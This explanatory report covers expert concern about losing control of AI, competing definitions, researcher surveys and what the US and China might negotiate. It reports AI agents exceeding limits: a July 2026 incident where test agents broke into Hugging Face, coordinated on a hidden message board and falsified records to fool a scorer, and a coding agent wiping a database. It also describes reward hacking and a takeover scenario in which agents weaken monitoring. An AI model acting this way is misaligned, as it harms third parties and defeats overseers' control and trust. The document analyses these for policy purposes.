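# Expert concern about losing control of AI, and what it means for agreements between rival states

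## What "loss of control" means and what could be negotiated

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Many AI researchers think this could happen with systems more capable than today's, and some put the chance of a resulting catastrophe at ten per cent or more. Governments have also discussed this concern with each other, especially those of the United States and China. Companies in the two countries compete to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

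The two governments have a reason to negotiate over loss of control of AI, since the danger could cross any border. Agreement is difficult because they distrust each other, the systems have commercial and military value, and people use "loss of control" to mean anything from a chatbot granting discounts against company policy to human extinction.

### Why a capable system might escape control

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and behaviour that earned a high score becomes more likely. The score stands in for what the developers want, but a model can score highly without doing what they want. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the old example of a boat-racing game in which the AI player learned to collect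 the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course. Developers call this reward hacking. It is a mild case of misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims other than those its developers or users intended. This is harmless in a boat game, but the worry is about the same fault in an agent, a model that has tools and acts over many steps with little supervision.

Deception makes misalignment harder to detect. If hiding a shortcut scores better than admitting to it, training can teach a model to hide it, even if no malice is involved. Developers learn what a model will do largely by testing it and reading records of what it has done, so a model that falsifies records, or behaves well only when tested, makes that evidence unreliable.

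Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, could also pass a fault from one generation to the next. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of a July 2026 hacking incident at OpenAI, was giving her personal view. In its scenario, agents inside an AI company set up a hidden deployment, running on the company's computers without its knowledge. They weaken the monitoring that should find them and recruit newer models, while the company hands over more and more of its research. By the time governments and armies depend on the same systems, the group can seize power. Cotra thought agents would probably be able to set up the hidden deployment within six months. She called the rest plausible, though it depends on people failing to notice for a long time.

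Humans can also lose control gradually, without any AI rebelling. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Kulveit and colleagues that the economy, culture and the state could each drift from what people want as AI takes over the work inside them, until humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This can happen without anyone making a mistake that looks large at the time, because each decision handed to software saves somebody money or effort immediately.

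### Rival definitions

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety group Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found no definition that policymakers could act on. It proposes sorting events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), which gives three degrees of loss of control.

Stix and colleagues use "deviation" for harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily, such as when a coding agent wiped a live database after its user had told it to change nothing. They do not count deviation as loss of control, though they allow that some deviations may be early warnings of worse. Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can contain only with difficulty. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports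 slow drastically before anyone gets the machines offline. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, with human extinction as the main case.

Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. That figure is the threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set in 2011 for a cyberattack of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Of the 12 scenarios concrete enough to price, eight fell between that threshold and existential catastrophe, four were extinctions, and none fell below the threshold. This is weaker support than it looks, because people who write scenarios write about disasters, so few small ones would be expected. Stix and colleagues also used one cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show an event that does little damage but that nobody can stop.

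Official texts differ on whether loss of control must be permanent. Stix and colleagues compare two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, already happens. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review with many contributors, requires systems to be outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which excludes anything on the market when Stix and colleagues wrote. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader than either, because it only requires a system to operate beyond its intended scope.

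Chin and colleagues object that these accounts define the loss but not control itself. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires four things: freedom to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and subordinate parts whose goals fit the whole. Any of these can fail without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. For example, courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence have lost some control, even though no AI system has gained any. Their insistence on asking who has lost control, and at what level, is useful for diplomacy. But their definition is so broad that it describes much of modern life, including fake evidence, deskilled workers and a shutdown at a cloud provider, and no government could promise to prevent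 all of that.

The term is even less settled in China. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. In it, the military lawyer Li Qiang starts from the ordinary word *shikong* and distinguishes between a system being unable to run according to set rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. Either is enough under his proposed definition, which sets no threshold of damage and doesn't require the loss to last. But the Chinese government framework he uses as his reference describes a far more extreme scenario, in which an AI leaps in intelligence, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control.

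### Misuse, malfunction and autonomous weapons

Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps to carry out. Most Western writing separates it from loss of control because the system is still obeying its user. The Tsinghua glossary, however, counts it as loss of control when terrorists obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons from a model, because the existing arms control system is then no longer under control.

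An operator can end an ordinary malfunction by stepping in. If stepping in fails, the malfunction becomes loss of control. Stix and colleagues argue that solving misalignment would not remove the danger, because a malfunction in a system with wide powers could set off the same chain of events as misalignment.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. If such a weapon does what its commander meant it to do, the commander is in control. Chin and colleagues nonetheless count the killing of combatants by these weapons as loss of control, arguing that the dead can no longer set goals. Stix and colleagues also found defence documents in which "loss of control" has another meaning, that an enemy has taken over the weapon.

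### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large open repository of AI models and datasets. No one at OpenAI had told them to do this. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. For the test, OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its public products, and it intended the agents to work in isolation, without internet access.

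Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 account for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, found traces of one another in a shared software store and turned it into a message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the agents already had a way to work out the flags. They wanted clues about the automatic scorer, which they believed would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

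The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Some declined to take part, but of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained falsified records of the agents' actions. As far as METR could tell, these were all small tests. Where the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the scorer, not a human. The percentages are estimates, because METR had six days on OpenAI's premises, worked within a scope that OpenAI had agreed, and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts.

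Human oversight failed for longer than the break-in lasted. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, the public broadcaster KQED reported, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing. OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach if it had covered this test.

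*Time* titled Booth's (2026) account of the incident *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote of models reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control", which seems to imply that real loss of control had not yet happened. A critic quoted by the news site Common Dreams rejected the phrase because the agents were working on an assigned task with a faulty reward. That explanation of the cause is fair and close to OpenAI's own, but it does not settle whether anyone could have directed or stopped the agents.

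Among specialists, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), gives the clearest yes. IST's warning scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, the fundamental compromise of control. IST rated this incident and two similar ones Level 2 because the behaviour had spread from test environments to real systems and several signs pointed the same way. IST published before METR had reported how many agents took part.

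The other verdicts in the table come from applying each definition's wording to the facts that OpenAI and METR reported.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the incident count? |
|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Damage above about $1.4 billion, hard to contain | No, a deviation |
| *International AI Safety Report* | No clear path to regaining control | No |
| EU code of practice | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Yes if read literally; no on the narrower reading that Stix and colleagues prefer |
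| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Among other things, operation beyond the intended scope | Yes |
| Chin and colleagues | People cannot set goals and reliably achieve them | Yes for OpenAI and Hugging Face, no for humanity |
| Tsinghua CISS | The system departs from intended objectives, or people cannot effectively oversee it | Yes, and for some weeks on both grounds |
| IST | A scale from 0 to 5 | Yes, Level 2 |

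Domestic law has the same problem. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", and three of the four kinds must involve actual harm. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought it "far from clear" that the break-in qualified, because it caused limited monetary harm and no injuries. They wrote in July, before METR described the falsified records. Those records strengthen the case that there was deception, but not that it showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* later reported, citing Politico, that the incident had not triggered California's law.

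### One clause, two readings

Suppose the United States and China had signed a clause in the spring of 2026 requiring each to warn the other of any "loss of control" over a frontier system. The United States would have had nothing to report in July under the wording of the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them. Under the Tsinghua wording, it would have had to warn China during the attack at the latest, and arguably in late May. Both readings are honest, but each government would also be tempted to read the clause narrowly for its own laboratories and broadly for the other's, and would then see the other's narrow reading as bad faith.

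Misuse would cause a second dispute. A Chinese official who followed the Tsinghua glossary could invoke the clause if a terrorist group got weapons knowledge from an American model. An American official could reply that the clause did not apply because the model had done what its user asked.

Borrowing from existing law would not help much either. The glossary suggests adapting two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions, but they would give opposite results here. "Effective control" requires direct orders for the particular acts, and nobody ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face, so control would be missing. "Overall control" depends on who trains, equips and organises the group. That sounds much like OpenAI's role, so under this test control would have been there all along.

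A better clause would name events that an outsider can observe, such as an AI system entering a third party's computers without permission. Arnold and Llerena similarly recommend that, under domestic law, loss of control should be enough to trigger a report, but a report should not depend on proving it.

### What adversaries could agree on

An adversary, in this setting, is a rival whose promise the other side cannot take on trust. The word does not imply war, or even the absence of common interests. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a Chinese open model helped with the defence against the American one. It does imply that each side will ask of any agreement what happens if the other cheats. The possible agreements run roughly from weakest to strongest:

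1. Shared terms: a common list of what counts as loss of control and as a serious incident. This gives away almost nothing, and the rest depends on it.
2. Incident warnings: an incident channel, meaning a standing line by which one government alerts the other. A government can pass on only what it knows, and in July 2026 OpenAI itself did not know for more than a week.
3. Shared safety research, for instance on monitoring agents or on teaching them to stop when a task is impossible. Each side would worry about handing over methods that also make models more capable.
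4. Testing rules: a duty on developers to check frontier systems for named dangers. After the Hugging Face incident, such rules would have to cover the safety of the tests themselves.
5. Pacing: deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily stopping it. OpenAI paused part of its training by its own choice after the incident; a treaty would have to hold both countries' companies to a common pace.
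6. A ban on building some class of system, most often superintelligence, either outright or until the parties agree that it is safe.

A binding limit is an agreed rule that caps or halts development, such as a ban or a pacing treaty. Binding limits create the strongest incentive to cheat, because a party that secretly keeps training while its rival holds back gains a lead. Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping the agreement, therefore matters far more for a ban than for a shared glossary.

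## How worried AI experts are, and why some are not

Whether a government should accept a binding limit on AI depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is without one. Nobody can measure that likelihood, so the debate relies on AI researchers' estimates. In the latest large survey, the median estimate was ten per cent, and some went as high as 100 per cent. The same researchers split almost evenly over whether AI should develop faster or slower.

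### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 round, for which the team contacted about 20,000 people who had recently published in six of these venues. Fifteen per cent, or 2,778 people, took part. Nearly all of them answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause and time frame they specified.

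| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents, 2023 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Only the middle row is about loss of control. The other two cover every route to disaster, including a war or a plague that people start with AI's help. The outcome in the middle row cannot be likelier than the one in the first, because a catastrophe from uncontrollable AI is also a catastrophe from AI advances. Yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were large and random, so the gap more plausibly arises because people find a disaster likelier when a question describes a specific scenario. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians from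 far fewer people, 149 for the general question and 162 for the one on control.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. About ten per cent of the 19,874 people invited replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio. The median answer to the general question was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. These figures replace the 5 and 16.2 per cent from 2023, which are still quoted. Portfolio gives no 2024 figure for the control question, so the 10 per cent from 2023 is still the one to use.

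Concern probably grew much less than the median, which doubled from five to ten per cent. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. In 2023, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least ten per cent, depending on the question. In 2024, 51 per cent did so across the three questions together. People tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from five to ten once more than half of respondents answer ten or higher.

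The new figures were also more than 18 months old when they came out. The researchers answered the survey a year and a half before the Hugging Face incident. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few people from frontier AI companies, which now publish less at the relevant conferences.

A quarter of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more. They disagree about how large the danger is, but about three-quarters gave at least 1 per cent, and few treat it as zero. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, therefore goes too far in concluding from this spread that the field cannot agree on anything.

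Most of the experts surveyed worry more about other harms than about extinction. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent saw cause for substantial or extreme concern in AI spreading false information, and 77 per cent in the manipulation of public opinion. The share was 46 per cent for a powerful AI system with badly set goals, the item closest to misalignment. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a ten per cent chance and still worry more about something more likely or more immediate.

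Well-known researchers also offer estimates, often over much shorter periods. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a ten per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," as International Business Times Australia reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The survey set no deadline, so his ten per cent is a far stronger claim than the survey's figure. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above ten per cent but called the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in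 the very near term", as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at the first two, likened the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at ten per cent or more, and called that number absurdly high. But *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, noted that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented among them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a wider range of estimates, from 99 per cent by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy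 to effectively zero by Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award.

### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, usually on questions about politics or economics that resolve within a year or two. They are much less worried about AI than AI experts are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported a median of 3 per cent for the AI experts and 0.38 per cent for the superforecasters. The question was narrower than the AI Impacts ones because it excluded disempowerment that people survive.

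Months of argument during the tournament did little to close the gap. The institute then tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. After weeks of discussion, neither side had moved far toward the other. Discussion among well-informed people does not seem to settle this question, which is discouraging for anyone who expects two governments to settle it before they negotiate.

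In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. An AI system did so in July 2025. This is a reason to trust both groups less on how fast AI improves, especially the superforecasters, but it is weak evidence about whether capable AI will kill anyone.

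The two groups have since come to expect similar timelines. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed a newer panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI better than most professionals at every mainly non-physical job. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If superforecasters are still less worried about extinction, they can hardly be so because they expect AGI later, and the disagreement would have to be about what happens once it exists.

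### Letters and joint statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Several hundred researchers and developers signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). Because the statement is short, gives no probability and proposes no policy, people who agree on little else could sign it. A signatory might think the risk is one per cent or fifty, and might want a ban or only more research.

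Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, are more specific. The dialogues bring together senior Western scientists, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and senior Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, the first Chinese winner of the Turing Award, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" for AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do these things. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to agree on verifiable red lines.

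Red lines of this kind name acts that an outsider can observe, but people can still dispute whether an act crosses one. The red line on cyberattacks requires serious financial loss or equivalent harm, and the Hugging Face break-in cost little money. The scientists attend as individuals, so their agreement shows that Chinese and American experts can write a common text, but it does not commit either government to it.

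*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from inside the AI industry, has more than 1,250 signatories, including researchers and executives at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It says that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* quotes these passages but describes the letter more strongly, as begging the US government to slow AI development down. Someone who wants AI to develop at full speed today could agree with the quoted passages, provided they also want a way to slow it down. In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio published a paper with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so the most prominent academic critics of the AI companies now sometimes write with the people who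 run them.

### What Chinese experts think

No survey as large as AI Impacts' covers China alone. The closest evidence comes from its 2023 survey, in which respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than the rest. They also expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years sooner. But Asia includes India, Japan and South Korea, and many of these researchers now work in the West.

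Individual Chinese scientists have discussed loss of control for years. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three of them, including Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen. In 2015 Huang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about machines surpassing the human brain, and in 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the dangers of AGI. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He has since argued for faster work on defences, although his own academy has produced little safety research. Zhou, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his laboratory does some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

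Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that nobody can fully explain or predict what a neural network does. In this sense, loss of control is an engineering defect of existing products, which is very different from the extinction Hinton talks about.

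Logogram argues that such statements are probably not meant for foreign readers, because most come from Chinese-language talks to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Chinese experts avoid contradicting the Communist Party, but they have some freedom where the Party has not settled its view, so what they choose to talk about is some evidence of what they believe.

Advisers closer to policy have other priorities. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, describes asking about a dozen people who inform Chinese regulation and company policy to rank AI risks over the coming decade, once in early 2024 and again in early 2026. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven in 2024. In 2026 they ranked it second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else. Catastrophic risk was also on the list, so it must have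 ranked far below both. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, and a dozen people cannot represent a government. Still, an American negotiator who starts with the risk of extinction may be talking to someone who has been thinking mainly about unemployment.

### Why some experts are not worried

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. A new AI method has to become a product, and then organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because they had to change their layout first. Hospitals and power companies are even slower to adopt technology they do not trust, because their mistakes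 are expensive and regulators watch them. A laboratory breakthrough therefore does not give a machine power over the world overnight, and people have time to notice and correct failures.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do only what its access allows, and people decide what access it gets. Security engineers already contain software and employees they do not fully trust by limiting permissions, monitoring activity and keeping the means to shut things off. Such controls do not require anyone to give a machine the right values. Companies also have a commercial reason to use these controls, because customers will not pay for a system that runs out of control.

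The Hugging Face incident gives this argument some support. The agents got out through ordinary failures of isolation, in a test that OpenAI's usual monitoring did not cover. But OpenAI failed to apply its controls despite having strong commercial reasons to do so. The point about slow adoption is also weakest for AI companies, which are quick to hand their research to their own systems and face little outside regulation. Ajeya Cotra's scenario of a hidden deployment begins with this internal use.

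LeCun argues that language models, because they learn to predict text, lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan reliably in it. He thinks making them larger will not fix this. In his view, the systems people fear would need a different design, and whoever invents it can build in limits. He also rejects the idea that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. Many researchers share at least his doubts about current methods. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 52 per cent said that human-level AI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19 per cent thought current methods were enough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

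The agents that broke into Hugging Face nevertheless ran on language models. They needed only skill with software and a badly designed test, without any wish to dominate people or much understanding of the physical world. LeCun could fairly answer that people contained the attack and that it was nothing like extinction. If his argument is correct, the worst outcomes are less likely for as long as companies keep building language models rather than another kind of AI, but it is less reassuring about bounded loss of control.

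The doubters can also find support in the *International AI Safety Report*, though it is not a sceptical document. The report notes that computer viruses have long spread in huge numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet, so losing control of software need not end in catastrophe. It also acknowledges that researchers have described only "in broad strokes" how loss of control could lead to catastrophe.

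Other critics question the motives behind the warnings. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors, and strict rules would burden smaller competitors more. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* add that talk of future disaster distracts from the discrimination, loss of privacy and weakened labour rights that AI already causes. They link the AI Impacts survey to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

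Some of the people concerned accept that the suspicion is reasonable. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be wary of her because the laboratory pays her. Jacob Coxon, who previously worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the fear is "not a marketing stunt" and that executives express it more strongly in private. Irving criticized the companies' conduct, saying that they exaggerate how much they need each other's agreement to slow down and could simply stop.

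Commercial motives may well shape what chief executives say in public, but they do not explain the survey results, because few of the people surveyed came from the frontier companies. A company's warning may also be correct even if the company profits from it.

### What the doubters would negotiate, and the case for precaution

Those who doubt that AI will escape control generally want governments to address how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning stronger defences against any attacker, whether or not they use AI. They oppose attempts to keep advanced AI in a few hands, because this concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed if those few fail. Other critics would first address the harms AI already causes, or its use in weapons.

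Only some items on this list suit an international agreement. A country can pass its own laws on biased hiring software or workplace surveillance without its rivals' help. But a virus that terrorists designed with AI would cross borders, and neither side will hold back on military use alone. Many of the worried researchers would agree with these priorities. In the 2024 survey, about seven in ten respondents said the risk of dangerous groups getting powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, well above the share who said the same about badly aimed AI.

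The usual reply to the doubters is that precaution makes sense even if they are right. About eight billion people are alive, so a one per cent chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths. People learn to handle most technologies by having accidents and correcting the cause, which would be impossible after an extinction. On this reasoning, it matters little whether the true chance is one per cent or ten.

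The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that any particular agreement is worth signing. That depends on how much the agreement would lower the risk and on the harm it would do, including by delaying medicines and other benefits of AI. Suppose a treaty removed a tenth of the danger. If the danger is ten per cent, the treaty would prevent 80 million expected deaths, and if it is one per cent, eight million. Preventing either number would justify large sacrifices. But a treaty that one side secretly breaks might not reduce the danger at all, or might increase it by leaving the less careful side ahead. The AI Impacts surveys include estimates of how likely disaster is, but none of how much a treaty would help.

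Someone who shares the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent could still support an incident channel, because it would cost little and would also carry warnings about misuse. States would give up much more under a ban on superintelligence, so the same person would need far better evidence that the ban would work before accepting it.

### What a negotiator can take from the numbers

A negotiator who cites the surveys will soon hear that worried people are more likely to answer them. Grace answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit because of the extinction questions. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of five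 per cent, the same as everyone else.

That last result is good evidence against the charge of bias. But if people who have hardly considered the matter give the same median as the whole group, five per cent may simply be what people say when a low number seems right and zero seems rash. Grace and colleagues did find that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, perhaps because reflection leads to worry or because worried people reflect more.

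Selection matters much more in smaller polls. Organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked the audience a version of the general question before the discussion began. The median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compared with five per cent among the researchers of 2023. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but the main reason is surely that people who attend an event on AI risk are not typical. In a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts in November 2026, three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Other respondents called it low, and some refused to give a number because too little is known, according to the Swedish news service Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. *Large language models put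 existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the question to 241 AI models. Their answer matches the researchers' latest median but adds no evidence, since the models learned from what people have written, quite possibly including reports of these surveys.

Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, one group of respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation. The two ought to arrive at nearly the same time, but the first group's forecast reached even odds in 2047 and the second's in 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the danger from AI. Their answers fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers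 are probably harder to sway, because they are used to numbers, but nobody knows by how much.

Weather forecasters learn how accurate they are by checking their forecasts against the weather many times a year. Experts forecasting human extinction have no such record to learn from, and better survey questions cannot fix that. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction at all, because there are no similar past events to count and no tested theory from which to calculate. That leaves personal judgement written as a percentage. AI Impacts largely concedes this and calls the forecasts rough estimates, but answers that governments have to guess anyway, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than one official's unstated guess. This is a fair answer, and it supports taking the danger seriously, but it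 does not support any calculation that depends on whether the risk is two per cent or twenty.

A low estimate can also depend on an unstated assumption about policy. A commenter on Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to restrict dangerous AI in time. Their low estimates would then depend on regulation succeeding, so a negotiator would be wrong to cite them as a reason not to regulate. AI Impacts did not specify in its questions what respondents should assume about regulation.

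Two delegations could agree on an exact probability and still disagree about how much risk is too much and what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgements of 272 experts, classed financial losses of $100 billion or more as catastrophic. On that scale, a loss of $1.4 billion, the threshold at which Stix and colleagues start to speak of loss of control, is only "severe".

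The surveys establish that concern about losing control is common among people who publish AI research, including many with no connection to AI companies or campaigns, so a government can no longer dismiss it as the belief of a few eccentrics. They do not establish that these people want AI to slow down. AI Impacts asked which pace of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In the 2023 survey, it told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which is roughly what a treaty would do if everyone kept it. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. By December 2024, slower and faster each had 34 per cent, though support for "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 per cent. In the small Cybernews poll of October 2026, nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most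 advanced systems.

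## How the concern has entered government talks since 2023

In November 2023, loss of control of AI was on the agenda of an international summit that both the United States and China attended. Since then, the two countries have agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, to keep talking about AI, and to set up an incident channel. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that both presidents also wanted a human involved in major military operations, but neither government has published such an agreement. Neither has accepted a binding limit on how its companies develop AI.

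### Bletchley and Woodside, November 2023

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Delegates discussed four kinds of risk, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary by Michael Frank published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies: misuse, unexpected abilities in new models, "rogue AI", and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intended it, and that problems of control were one possible cause.

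The delegates considered the systems of 2023 "relatively easily controlled" and not an existential risk, and they expected testing to reveal dangerous abilities in later ones. They also resolved to define a set of decisions that nobody should hand to an AI system. That resolution covers what people choose to delegate, but not a system that acts against its operators' wishes, which is what most of the worried researchers fear.

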